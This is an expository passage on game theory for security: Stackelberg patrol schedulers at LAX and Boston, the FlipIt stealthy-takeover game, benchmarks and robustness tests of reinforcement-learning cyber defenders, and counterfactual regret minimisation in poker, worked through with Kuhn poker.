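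This makes the problem much harder. With eight options for each of four types, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations of responses, and the older method solves a separate problem for each one. ARMOR's solver, DOBSS, combines them into a single problem. For each type *l* and each option *j*, it has a variable *q* that equals 1 if that type chooses that option and 0 if not. It also has a number *a*ˡ for each type's best available payoff, and the condition

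$$0 \le a^{l} - U_a^{l}(j) \le (1 - q_j^{l})\,M$$

where *M* is a very large number. The left half makes *a*ˡ at least as large as the payoff from every option. The right half has no effect when *q* is 0, because *M* is so large. When *q* is 1, it forces the chosen option's payoff to equal *a*ˡ, so each type can choose only a best response. DOBSS then maximises the defender's average payoff, weighted by the probability of each type. This objective multiplies the patrol probabilities by the *q* variables, but a change of variables makes it linear, so an ordinary integer-programming package can solve it.

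Pita and colleagues tested DOBSS on a week of dog patrols at LAX. The police had up to 784 possible actions, and each type of attacker had eight, since it could attack one of seven terminals or not attack. DOBSS solved the game with all four types of attacker within 80 seconds. The older method solved it with two types but could not finish with three in 20 minutes.

ARMOR then draws a schedule at random from the solution. If the best strategy for two checkpoints on three roads is to cover roads A and B with probability 70%, and each of the other pairs with probability 15%, ARMOR picks a pair with those odds. Officers can require or forbid a checkpoint, and ARMOR warns them if this seriously distorts the randomisation. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) reports that in practice the officers chose not to modify its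 schedules.

### Scheduling air marshals

The air marshals' problem is much larger, with thousands of flights a day, and each marshal can cover only flights that fit together in a trip. Suppose a single marshal can take either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. No schedule can cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each and leave flight 2 uncovered, even though those probabilities add up to one and there is one marshal. The solver therefore has to check that real trips can produce the coverage it calculates.

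*Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, describes ASPEN, a solver that does this for IRIS. It starts with a few complete assignments of marshals to trips and finds the best mixture of them. It then searches for a new assignment that could improve the result, adds it and solves again, repeating these steps until no further assignment would help. The double-oracle method, which researchers also use to train game-playing agents, builds up strategies in a similar way.

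Someone also has to supply the payoffs. One test covered 2,571 flights, which would have required 10,284 separate values. IRIS calculated these from attributes of the flights, so the user had to enter only 114 values.

### Attackers who make mistakes

ARMOR and IRIS assume that the attacker always picks the best target. PROTECT drops this assumption. It uses *quantal response*, a model from behavioural economics in which people choose better options more often but sometimes err. The probability that the attacker chooses target *i* is

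$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_a(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_a(j)}}$$

where *λ* measures how reliably the attacker picks the better target. At *λ* = 0, the attacker chooses at random. As *λ* grows, it comes closer and closer to always choosing the best target. If the defender in the guard game tosses a coin, the attacker earns 2.0 on average at the first target and 0.5 at the second. With *λ* = 1.5, it attacks the first target about 90% of the time.

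Laboratory studies had found that quantal response predicted people's choices in security games better than competing models, and Coast Guard headquarters and a team of mock attackers also influenced the change. Coast Guard experts ruled out both a random attacker and a perfectly rational one, and settled on a range for *λ* from 0.5 to 4. With the Boston payoffs, a value of 4 is already close to perfect rationality. Shieh and colleagues chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result across the range. They had no record of attacks on Boston from which to estimate *λ*, and they describe choosing its value as an unsolved problem. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) report in *PROTECT* that, to their knowledge, this was the first real-world deployment of quantal response.

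A defender who plans for an attacker's mistakes can lose more if the attacker makes none. The safe strategy in the guard game puts the guard at the first target 80% of the time and loses 0.80 per attack. Against an attacker with *λ* = 1.5, raising this to 89% would cut the average loss to 0.74. But a fully rational attacker would then always hit the second target and gain 0.89.

PROTECT also models each patrol as a boat trip that leaves a base, visits some of nine areas and returns within a time limit. A longer stop at an area has a better chance of catching an attacker. The number of possible routes grows very quickly with the time limit, so PROTECT merges routes that provide the same protection in a different order and discards any route that provides less protection than another in every area. With a 90-minute limit, this cut the memory required from 540 megabytes to 20. The software then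 chooses one of the remaining patrols and picks at random among the routes that carry it out.

Some of the random schedules looked wrong to the Coast Guard. One user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days, and asked whether the program had a fault. If each of 60 start times is equally likely to be any of 24 hours, about two hours will go unused on average, so the gap was to be expected. People who write schedules by hand tend to avoid such gaps and repetitions, and an attacker can exploit that. Before ARMOR, the LAX police had added random changes to their rota, but they never used the same checkpoint on two consecutive days, so anyone who saw a checkpoint on a road could tell that the road would be clear the next day.

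### Tests in simulations and with volunteers

Jain and colleagues compared ARMOR's dog patrols with patrols that chose every terminal equally often. In their game models of LAX, the police received an average payoff of −1.47 with six dog teams choosing terminals with equal probability, 1.11 with three teams using ARMOR's probabilities, and 4.41 with six teams using ARMOR's probabilities. They also simulated an attacker who watched one checkpoint move among five roads for up to 100 days and looked for patterns. ARMOR did better on average than a fixed cycle or a random schedule that never repeated a checkpoint on consecutive days.

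The comparison between ARMOR's schedule and one with equal probabilities scored both using the payoffs and attacker model that ARMOR had used to choose its schedule, so ARMOR's schedule could not have scored lower. The comparison measures how much ARMOR's weighting improves on equal probabilities if the model is right.

Shieh and colleagues tested PROTECT against attackers it was not designed for by varying *λ* from 0 to 6, and compared its strategy with one designed for a fully rational attacker. PROTECT's strategy did better over the range the Coast Guard considered realistic. Its advantage grew when they added random errors to the boats' coverage of each target. The strategy for a rational attacker leaves several targets equally attractive, so a missed patrol at any of them creates a weak point. PROTECT's strategy usually has only one weakest target, so errors elsewhere do less harm.

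Human attackers may not fit either model. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes experiments in which volunteers tried to steal gold from pirates, in a game designed to resemble an attack on a terminal. The volunteers knew the payoffs and earned more money the better they did. The researchers varied the payoffs and how much of the pirates' defence the volunteers could see, from nothing to everything. ARMOR's strategy beat equal probabilities in every condition, often by a wide margin. Strategies that exploited the volunteers' typical mistakes did even better against some of them. This is stronger evidence than the simulations because real people chose the attacks, but volunteers playing for small payments may not choose as terrorists would.

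### Patrol records and mock attackers

LAX checkpoints caught more offenders after the airport deployed ARMOR. They detected 4 drug-related offences in the 15 months before and 30 in 2008. In January 2009 alone, police found guns in seven stops. However, Taylor and colleagues note that the police had previously staffed only one checkpoint on any given day and that a larger budget now paid for several. More checkpoints would have caught more people with any schedule, so the figures are weak evidence for the value of randomisation.

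The records from Boston are more direct evidence of what PROTECT changed. Before PROTECT, the Coast Guard ran many patrols on one day of the week and few on another, and on some days it visited valuable targets less often than minor ones. With PROTECT, there was no longer a day with few patrols for an attacker to exploit, and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week.

The Coast Guard also had a team of mock attackers assess the port from the point of view of people linked to al-Qaeda. The team judged that patrols deterred attacks better after PROTECT than before. Boat crews had no documented reports of illicit activity before PROTECT but began to report some afterwards, although the Coast Guard had added no boats or staff. But the mock attackers had given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, and Shieh and colleagues credit the improvement to both PROTECT and this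 guidance.

### Attacks that never happen

A patrol that deters an attack may leave no evidence that it did. James Butts, who directed law enforcement at the Los Angeles airports, told USC's Viterbi School of Engineering that the safest way to protect an airport was to disrupt a plot while the attackers were still watching. But the police may never learn of attackers who give up at that stage. Terrorist attacks are also too rare to compare rates before and after the patrols were introduced, and adversaries won't cooperate in an evaluation (Tambe, 2012).

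Taylor and colleagues consider it impractical at best, and possibly unethical, to test ARMOR by alternating it with the old schedules. Jain and colleagues add that such a test might not work, because attackers who saw the police switching between methods would respond to the mixture.

The payoffs are a further weakness, because police and risk analysts had to estimate what attackers want, and small errors can matter. In the two-target game above, suppose an uncovered target 1 is worth 5 to the attacker instead of the estimated 4. A defender who covers it 5/11 of the time expects an attack on target 2 and a payoff of 2.27. The attacker goes to target 1 instead, and the defender gets 0.64. Taylor and colleagues accept that arbitrary changes to the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily, but they found some stability at LAX. When they multiplied the police's loss from a successful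 attack by four, the best strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed only slightly with two. However, that test did not vary the attackers' payoffs, which are the hardest to estimate.

The designers reply that no single test can settle the matter, but many imperfect tests together can provide evidence. Mathematical analysis is precise but relies on the model. Experiments test the model on volunteers rather than real attackers. Expert reviews cover the whole airport, though they don't quantify its security. In ARMOR's case, all three favoured the software over both the old rota and a schedule that gave every option equal probability, and the police kept using it. Taylor and colleagues concede that they had no effective measure of deterrence and had not measured the cost of deploying the system.

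This reply convincingly supports the modest claim that ARMOR removes flaws from patrol rotas. Anyone can see that a rota is flawed if it repeats, or never uses the same road twice running, without knowing what terrorists want. The evidence can't show how many attacks the systems prevented, or whether would-be attackers chose another airport. Taylor and colleagues would count attackers going elsewhere as a success, since ARMOR's job is to protect LAX.

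### Later use and wrong attacker models

Tambe said in 2016 that all the systems were still in use, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security*. The Coast Guard was running PROTECT in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston. ARMOR had moved to Armorway, a private company run by Tambe's former students.

Researchers were still working on how to defend against an attacker whom the model describes wrongly. Tambe and colleagues list separate methods for errors in the payoffs, patrols that don't go to plan and attackers who misjudge what they see, but no method that handled all three. They also had no formal model of how an attacker learns about a patrol and decides when further surveillance is no longer worthwhile. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* relaxes another assumption by allowing for attackers who can observe only part of what the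 defender does.

A defender can avoid estimating the attacker's payoffs by choosing the coverage that gives the highest worst-case payoff. In the two-target game, covering target 1 for 52% of the time gives the defender 1.16 whichever target is attacked. That is about half of the 2.27 the defender could get with correct estimates, but nearly twice the 0.64 it got when one estimate was wrong.

Better data would reduce the need for such caution. Tambe's group had very little data on past attacks at airports and ports. It later built PAWS, which plans patrols against poachers. Poachers strike often, so the group can learn how they behave from wildlife agencies' long records of poaching.

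## Taking back control of a computer from a hidden attacker

Unlike an attack on an airport, a break-in on a computer network may go unnoticed by the owner, because an intruder can copy passwords and documents for months without causing visible damage. The owner can lock the intruder out by changing the passwords or reinstalling the software, but this costs money and interrupts work. The effort is wasted if nobody had broken in, and an intruder who was locked out may return the next day.

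*FlipIt* (2013), by van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, introduces a game of the same name in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a computer, a password or an encryption key. Each has a panel with a button and a light. Pressing the button costs a fixed amount and gives the player control. The light flashes if the press took control from the other player. If it doesn't flash, the player already had control and wasted the move. Neither player can see the other's panel, so they can find out who is in control only by pressing their own button.

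A player's *benefit* is the share of the time it has control, minus the average cost of its moves per day. Costs are measured in time, so a cost of 5 means that one move cancels out the benefit of five days of control. The players' shares of control add up to one, but the sum of their benefits also depends on how often they move, so FlipIt is a general-sum game. Both players would gain if they agreed to move half as often.

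### Two regular timetables

Suppose that each side moves at regular intervals from a random starting time and learns nothing about the other's timing. The defender moves *a*₀ times a day at a cost of *k*₀ per move, and the attacker moves *a*₁ times a day at a cost of *k*₁. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the attacker breaks in during a fraction *a*₁/*a*₀ of the intervals between the defender's moves. The break-in is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so the attacker then has control for half of it on average. The benefits are

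$$B_0 = 1 - \frac{a_1}{2a_0} - k_0 a_0, \qquad B_1 = \frac{a_1}{2a_0} - k_1 a_1 = a_1\left(\frac{1}{2a_0} - k_1\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the attacker's average profit per break-in. If it is negative, the attacker should give up, and if it is positive, the attacker should break in more often, so in equilibrium it must be zero. This gives *a*₀ = 1/(2*k*₁).

The defender must also have no reason to change its rate. For each unit increase in that rate, a slight increase adds *a*₁/(2*a*₀²) to the defender's share of control and *k*₀ to its costs. These must be equal, and substituting for *a*₀ gives *a*₁ = *k*₀/(2*k*₁²). The two rates form a Nash equilibrium when *k*₀ is less than *k*₁. The defender's benefit is then 1 − *k*₀/*k*₁, and the attacker's is zero.

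For example, suppose each player's score is the number of days it has control, minus one day for each reinstallation by the defender or five days for each break-in by the attacker. The defender reinstalls every 10 days, and the attacker breaks in every 50 days. The attacker has control 10% of the time, but its break-ins subtract the same amount, so it nets zero. The defender has control 90% of the time and loses 10% to reinstalling, which leaves a net score of 0.8 per day.

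If reinstalling became half as expensive, the defender would still do it every 10 days, but the attacker would break in only once every 100 days, and the defender would net 0.9. When both sides have equal costs, both net zero. The attacker has the advantage when its moves cost less than the defender's. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to lower the cost of their moves, for instance by running software on virtual machines that they can quickly rebuild from a clean copy.

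Commitment helps the defender in FlipIt, as it did with patrols. If the defender announces that it will reinstall slightly more often than every 10 days, an attacker who believes this does best by giving up. The defender then nets almost 0.9 instead of 0.8.

### An attacker who learns the timetable

Attackers can often find out when the defender last acted. A stolen password, for instance, stops working when its owner changes it. Van Dijk and colleagues model this with an attacker who learns, on each move, the exact time of the defender's last move. If the defender reinstalls on a regular timetable, this attacker soon knows when every future reinstallation will happen and breaks in again immediately after each one. A defender who reinstalls every 10 days then has control for almost none of the time, despite the work of reinstalling.

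The defender can prevent this by drawing each waiting time at random from an *exponential distribution*. The chance of a reinstallation in the next hour is then always the same, however long ago the last one was, so knowing the time of the last one doesn't help to predict the next. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that the attacker's best reply is to ignore this information and break in at regular intervals, or to give up. If the defender moves at an average rate *λ*, the attacker's best interval *δ* satisfies

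$$e^{-\lambda\delta}(1 + \lambda\delta) = 1 - \lambda k_1$$

With the same costs as before and an average of 10 days between reinstallations, *δ* is about 16.8 days. The table compares the defender's options.

| Defender's timing | Attacker knows last move? | Attacker's reply | Defender in control | Defender's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 days | No | Every 50 days (equilibrium) | 90% | 0.80 |
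| Every 10 days | Yes | Just after each reinstallation | About 0% | −0.10 |
| Random, 10 days on average | Yes | Every 16.8 days | 52% | 0.42 |
| Random, 5 days on average | Yes | Gives up | 100% | 0.80 |

In the bottom row, a break-in uses resources worth five days of control and gains the attacker no more than five days on average, so it isn't worth making. A defender who reinstalls on a regular timetable, slightly more often than every five days, also drives the attacker out. Random timing is therefore most valuable to a defender who lacks the resources to reinstall that often.

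Exponential timing still wastes some moves because it sometimes schedules two reinstallations in quick succession. Van Dijk and colleagues tried adding a fixed delay before each random wait. In simulations where the attacker's moves cost four times as much as the defender's, this raised the defender's benefit from 0.75 to 0.86. They left open which random timetable is best.

### Learning when to move

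All these calculations assume that a player knows the opponent's strategy or can work it out. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) built a program that learns to play FlipIt without this knowledge, using *Q-learning*, a reinforcement learning method. At each tick of the clock, the program chooses whether to move or wait. It keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation *s*. A situation can be the time since the opponent's last known move, the time since the program's own last move, or both.

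Waiting earns a reward of zero, and moving while already in control earns a penalty equal to the cost of the move. Taking control earns a reward that is larger if the opponent usually leaves longer gaps between its moves. After choosing action *a* and receiving reward *r*, the program updates its table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \frac{1}{n+1}\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

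Here *n* is the number of times the program has already tried that action in that situation, *s*′ is the next situation, and *γ* sets how much future rewards count. The program usually picks the action with the higher value but sometimes picks at random, in case another action turns out to be better.

Oakley and Oprea proved that with *γ* = 0 the program eventually learns the best reply to an opponent that moves at regular intervals, which is to move just after the opponent does. In one test, the opponent moved every 50 ticks, and the program came close to the highest possible benefit in as few as 8,000 ticks, or 160 of the opponent's moves. A defender who reinstalls every 10 days would take more than four years to make that many moves. Exponential timing was often harder to learn against. The program needed about 16,000 ticks when the penalty for moving was small, and up to about 4 million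 when it was large.

The opponents in these tests never changed their strategy in response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game* (2020) applied neural networks to FlipIt and extended the game to more than two players.

### Simulated networks

FlipIt treats a whole network as one object that changes hands in a single move. In practice, an intruder usually takes over one machine and then tries to reach others, and the defender has to decide which machines to check, isolate or rebuild. Researchers use simulators to train defenders for these decisions. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim models an intruder who moves between machines by exploiting their weaknesses. CybORG, the most widely used simulator for defence, can run as a fast simulation or on virtual machines, according to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026).

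CybORG is the basis of the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests for automated defenders. In CAGE 2, the network has 16 machines, and the attacker tries to reach one important server. The organisers supplied two scripted attackers. B-Line follows a preset fastest route to the server, while Meander explores each part of the network before moving on. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) describes a defender that outperformed CARDIFF, the top entry on the leaderboard.

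CAGE 4 has a larger network and a team of five defending agents. Each sees only part of the network, and *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) notes that they can exchange only limited information and all receive the same score. Analysing a machine or setting up a decoy takes an agent two steps, removing an intruder's program takes three, and restoring the machine from a clean copy takes five. The scripted attacker scans for machines, breaks in, gains full control and then disrupts services. Over 500 steps, the defenders lose points when users can't work or reach a service and when the attacker completes a disruptive action, so scores closer to zero are better.

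Two CAGE 4 defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, have become the standard comparisons because their developers released the trained programs. KEEP represents the network as a graph of machines and connections, and scored −193.68 on the leaderboard. H-MARL Expert divides the defence into smaller tasks and uses expert rules to choose between them, and its developers reported a score of −129.53. Both learned by *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that changes a policy in small steps.

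Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) reproduced both scores in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, but found that small differences on the leaderboard mean little. The top two entries are only 4.65 points apart, while two runs of the same KEEP policy on the same 100 episodes differed by up to 14.9 points because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. Scores varied even more across training runs, ranging from −317 to −190 when they retrained KEEP three times after repairing two faults in its training code.

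They also found that the simulator deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. These deductions account for 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert in their runs, so most of H-MARL's lead comes from ordering fewer restorations rather than from keeping more services running.

### Attackers the defenders have not met

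A defender that trains against a single scripted attacker may learn that script's patterns rather than how to defend the network. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training new attackers against defenders that had finished training and could no longer learn. Some attackers used ordinary reinforcement learning. Others used a language model trained to plan attacks and a second model that turned the plans into programs. The table gives the defenders' average scores in CAGE 4 and in CyberWheel, a simulator in which defenders can earn positive scores.

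| Defender | Scripted attacker | Reinforcement-learning attacker | Language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, like KEEP | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| Another version of H-MARL | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| Five separately trained agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| CyberWheel defender | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

The CyberWheel defender had trained against a scripted attacker, and both kinds of trained attacker wiped out its score. In CAGE 4, the reinforcement-learning attacker roughly doubled H-MARL Expert's losses. But it did less damage to the other version of H-MARL than the scripted attacker did, so it can't have been a best response to that defender.

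A stronger attacker would lower any defender's score, however, so not all of these losses are due to flaws in the defenders. Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker by hand, without training it against any defender. It can do the same things as the script but takes full control of machines faster and keeps returning to those it already controls. Against it, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843. H-MARL Expert scored almost the same against the language-model attacker, which may therefore have won by being aggressive rather than by finding a weakness peculiar to H-MARL.

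A defender with more information could have responded better. Rice and colleagues added a simple rule that triggered extra restorations based on which machines the attacker actually held. It recovered between 59% and 67% of the extra losses, depending on the defender. No real defender has such complete information about its network, so this doesn't show how much a better-trained one could have saved.

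Some defenders do cope with unfamiliar attack scripts. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) trained graph-based defenders for CAGE 2 and found that they did about as well against unseen attackers as an earlier hierarchical defender. But in Masukawa and colleagues' CAGE 4 tests, a graph-based defender's losses rose by the largest percentage. An unfamiliar script is also a much easier test than an attacker trained to beat that particular defender.

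The obvious remedy is to train the attacker and defender together, so that the defender trains on each weakness the attacker finds. Masukawa and colleagues propose this as future work, so they haven't measured how much it would help. Joint training could also run into the cycles that affect self-play, unless the defender keeps practising against a range of attackers.

### From simulation to real machines

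A defender also has to cope with differences between the simulator and a real network. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides these into differences in the network itself and flaws in how the designers set up the task. For example, if the simulator leaves out ordinary users, a defender may learn to stop attacks in ways that would also keep people from working.

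Even moving a trained agent between simulators can be hard. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained an attacker in CyberWheel and tested it in CyberBattleSim without retraining. They translated its observations and actions by hand, but it won none of 20 episodes. It won all 20 after they added a neural network trained to make observations from the two simulators look alike. In a third simulator, NetSecGame, whose design is closer to CyberWheel's, the hand translation alone gave a win rate of 47%, and the neural network didn't improve on it. The trained agents were attackers, so the results don't show how well a defender would transfer.

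In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested defenders on a network of 37 virtual machines. The defenders had trained in a simulator against several kinds of attacker and on varied network layouts. On the virtual machines, they faced an automated attacker for two hours at a time while simulated users sent emails and opened files. The defenders could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. They lost points for the time the attacker held a machine and for the time their own actions kept one unavailable.

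The attacker was set either to explore widely or to follow the fastest path to a payroll server. The table gives average scores with users present.

| Defender | Exploring attacker | Direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −10,875 | −2,883 |
| Reacts to every alert | −12,157 | −9,525 |
| Trained with accurate alerts | −14,270 | −13,205 |
| Trained with some false and missed alerts | −8,597 | −5,812 |
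| People with experience of log analysis | −2,875 | −2,956 |

The defender that had trained with imperfect alerts beat the simple rule against both attackers. But against the direct attacker, doing nothing was better than any automated defence, because that attacker took few valuable machines and shutting machines down lost many points. The trained defenders reacted to too many false alarms. The better one had trained with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each type of attack step, but the real rate with users present averaged 3.3%. Without users, it scored −3,214 against the direct attacker instead of −5,812. Only five people played as defenders, so their scores are rough estimates, but against the exploring attacker they lost about a third as many points as the best trained defender.

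Training on the real network would avoid the gap between simulation and reality, but practice there is slow. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender on eight virtual machines running real software, with simulated users. An episode lasts about eight minutes, so three days of training allows only about 500 episodes run one after another. Their program uses these episodes to model how the network behaves, then does most of its practice inside the model. It also separates the effects of its own actions from those of ordinary users and estimates what kind of attacker it faces.

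After three days, it lost about half as much per episode as two standard reinforcement-learning methods given the same computing budget. One of the two attackers withdrew at the first sign of a decoy, and the other carried on if the target seemed valuable enough. Both followed fixed rules, and Du and Kiekintveld excluded attackers that retrain against the defender.

Many organisations already use automatic rules that isolate or rebuild a machine when an alert matches a known pattern. As of November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no defender on a production network that had learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

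## Poker and the measurement of exploitability

Researchers have to train new attackers to find out how exploitable a network defender is, and a better attacker could always do more damage than the ones they trained. In small versions of poker, by contrast, a computer can calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win. Two-player poker is also zero-sum, so an unexploitable strategy exists, and exploitability measures how close a program comes to it.

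In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, players measure results in *big blinds* per 100 hands. The big blind is a forced bet that one player makes at the start of each hand. A strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, and a player who folds every hand in a two-player game loses 75.

### Bluffing with three cards

The mathematician Harold Kuhn published a tiny version of poker in 1950. Two players, Ann and Ben, each put one chip in the pot and take one card from a deck that contains only a jack, a queen and a king. Ann acts first and can bet one more chip or pass. If she bets, Ben can call by matching the bet, or fold and lose his chip. If she passes, Ben can also pass, or he can bet one chip, and Ann must then call or fold. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins the pot.

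Suppose Ann passes and Ben has the jack. He will lose if he passes as well, so his only hope is to bet and make Ann fold. Ben always bets the king in this position, and he bluffs with the jack with probability *b*. If Ann has the queen, folding costs her 1 chip. Calling wins 2 if Ben has the jack and loses 2 if he has the king, so on average it earns

$$\frac{2b - 2}{1 + b}$$

This equals −1 when *b* = 1/3. Ann should always fold the queen if Ben bluffs less often than that, and always call if he bluffs more often. When *b* = 1/3, a quarter of his bets are bluffs, and calling and folding are equally good for her.

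Ann also has to be unpredictable. In her simplest equilibrium strategy, she always passes at first, then, if Ben bets, calls with the queen a third of the time and with the king every time. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) lists the others. Ann can open by betting the jack with any probability *α* up to 1/3, as long as she bets the king with probability 3*α* and calls with the queen with probability 1/3 + *α*. A quarter of her opening bets are then bluffs too. With any of these strategies, she loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, or 5.6 chips per 100 hands, because Ben has the advantage of acting second.

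The table shows what happens if Ben changes how often he bluffs with the jack and otherwise sticks to his equilibrium strategy.

| Ben bluffs | Ann's best reply with the queen | Ann's result per 100 hands | Ben's exploitability per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | +5.6 | 11.1 |
| A third of the time | Either | −5.6 | 0 |
| Always | Call | +16.7 | 22.2 |

Bluffing therefore follows from the arithmetic of mixed strategies and needs no theory of psychology.

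### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Algebra is enough for a game with three cards, but larger games need an algorithm. Most strong poker programs use *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced in 2007. The program plays both sides of the game over many rounds. In each round, it does the following at every information set, meaning every situation that a player can distinguish from others:

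1. For each available action, calculate what the player would earn on average by taking it, if both players otherwise kept to their current strategies. Subtract what the current strategy earns there. The difference is the player's *regret* for not having taken that action.
2. Multiply the regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to this situation if the player did everything possible to reach it.
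3. Add the result to a running total for that action.
4. In the next round, choose each action with a probability proportional to its total. Actions with negative totals get a probability of zero. If no total is positive, choose all actions equally often.

The last step is called *regret matching*. As formulas, the average regret for action *a* at information set *I* after *T* rounds, and the probability of choosing it in the next round, are

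$$R^T(I,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{-i}^{t}(I)\,\big[u_i^t(I,a) - u_i^t(I)\big], \qquad \sigma^{T+1}(I,a) = \frac{R^{T,+}(I,a)}{\sum_{a'} R^{T,+}(I,a')}$$

Here *π*₋ᵢ is the probability from step 2, the two *u* terms are the payoffs from step 1, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Dividing by *T* doesn't affect the probabilities, so the program can work with totals.

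The method is "counterfactual" because step 2 leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the situation. Otherwise, a player who had stopped passing with the queen would learn nothing more about how to play after a pass, and might never discover that passing had become worthwhile. Step 2 must still include the opponent's probability, because a mistake matters less in a situation that rarely arises.

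Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is no larger than the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. The program can therefore reduce the regret at each information set separately, without listing complete strategies.

### Two rounds by hand

Ann's first move with the jack shows how the totals work. In round 1, both players choose every action half the time. If Ann bets, she wins 1 when Ben folds and loses 2 when he calls, so she averages (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. If she passes, she loses 1 when Ben passes too. When he bets, she loses 1 by folding or 2 by calling, for an average loss of 1.5. Passing therefore averages −1.25, and her current mixture of the two averages −0.875.

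Her regret is +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for passing. Ben could have the queen or the king, and each deal has probability 1/6. The totals are therefore 2 × 0.375/6 = +1/8 for betting and −1/8 for passing. Only betting has a positive total, so in round 2 Ann always bets the jack.

Ben updates his strategy at the same time. Against a player who bets at random, calling with the queen or king does better than folding, so in round 2 he always calls with them. Ann's bet with the jack now loses 2 every time. Passing would have lost only 1, because she has also learned to fold the jack if Ben bets. Her regret for passing is +1 in each of the two deals, which adds 1/3 to her total regret for passing. Her total regret for betting doesn't change, because she bet.

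| Round | Ann bets the jack | Total for betting afterwards | Total for passing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| 2 | 100% | 1/8 | 5/24 |
| 3 | 37.5% | | |

The 37.5% is 1/8 divided by the sum of 1/8 and 5/24. It is already close to the range of 0 to 1/3 that the equilibrium strategies allow, but it will change again because Ann's other choices and Ben's choices are still changing.

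Round 2 also shows the effect of the weighting. Ann now bets every card, so Ben never sees a pass. His decisions after a pass get a weight of zero, so their totals don't change. Ann's decisions after passing still get their full weight, even though she never passes.

### Why the average strategy approaches equilibrium

The strategies in individual rounds can keep swinging, like the guard and the attacker who chased each other between two targets. CFR's final strategy is the average over all rounds. At each information set, this average gives more weight to rounds in which the player's own strategy was more likely to reach that situation.

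The reason for averaging is a short calculation. Ann's average regret is what her best fixed strategy would have earned against Ben's average strategy, minus what she actually earned per round. Ben's regret has the same form. Whatever Ann actually earned, Ben lost, so these terms cancel when the two regrets are added:

$$R_{\text{Ann}} + R_{\text{Ben}} = \max_{\sigma} u_{\text{Ann}}(\sigma, \bar\sigma_{\text{Ben}}) + \max_{\sigma} u_{\text{Ben}}(\bar\sigma_{\text{Ann}}, \sigma)$$

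The right-hand side is the combined exploitability of the two average strategies and is zero only at an equilibrium. If each player's average regret is below *ε*, neither can gain more than 2*ε* by switching to a best response. The argument doesn't apply to the strategies in the last round. Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that the upper limit on average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, so halving the limit takes four times as many rounds.

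### From three cards to a full deck

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares five public cards, dealt in stages between four rounds of betting. The *limit* version fixes the size of each bet. The two-player limit game still has about 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets, so the first CFR programs played a simplified version. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands into ten groups at each stage by strength and potential to improve, and treated all hands in a group as identical.

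The program ran two billion rounds in less than 14 days on four processors. In the simplified game, a perfect opponent would have won only about 0.2 big blinds per 100 hands against the resulting strategy. But an opponent in the real game can tell apart hands that the program treats as the same, so it may win far more.

Cepheus, a program from the University of Alberta, removed this gap in 2015 by solving limit hold'em for two players without grouping any hands. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) reports that the computation took more than 900 processor-years and the strategy filled 11 terabytes. Cepheus's developers calculated that a perfect opponent would win just under 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands against it. They called the game essentially solved because a person who played against Cepheus for a lifetime could not reliably tell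 that it was beatable.

*No-limit* hold'em lets players bet any number of their chips, and the competition version has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Nobody could compute a best response to a program in a game of this size, so researchers ranked programs by playing them against each other. Designers simplified the bets as well as the cards. A program might include only a few bet sizes and treat any other bet as the most similar of those.

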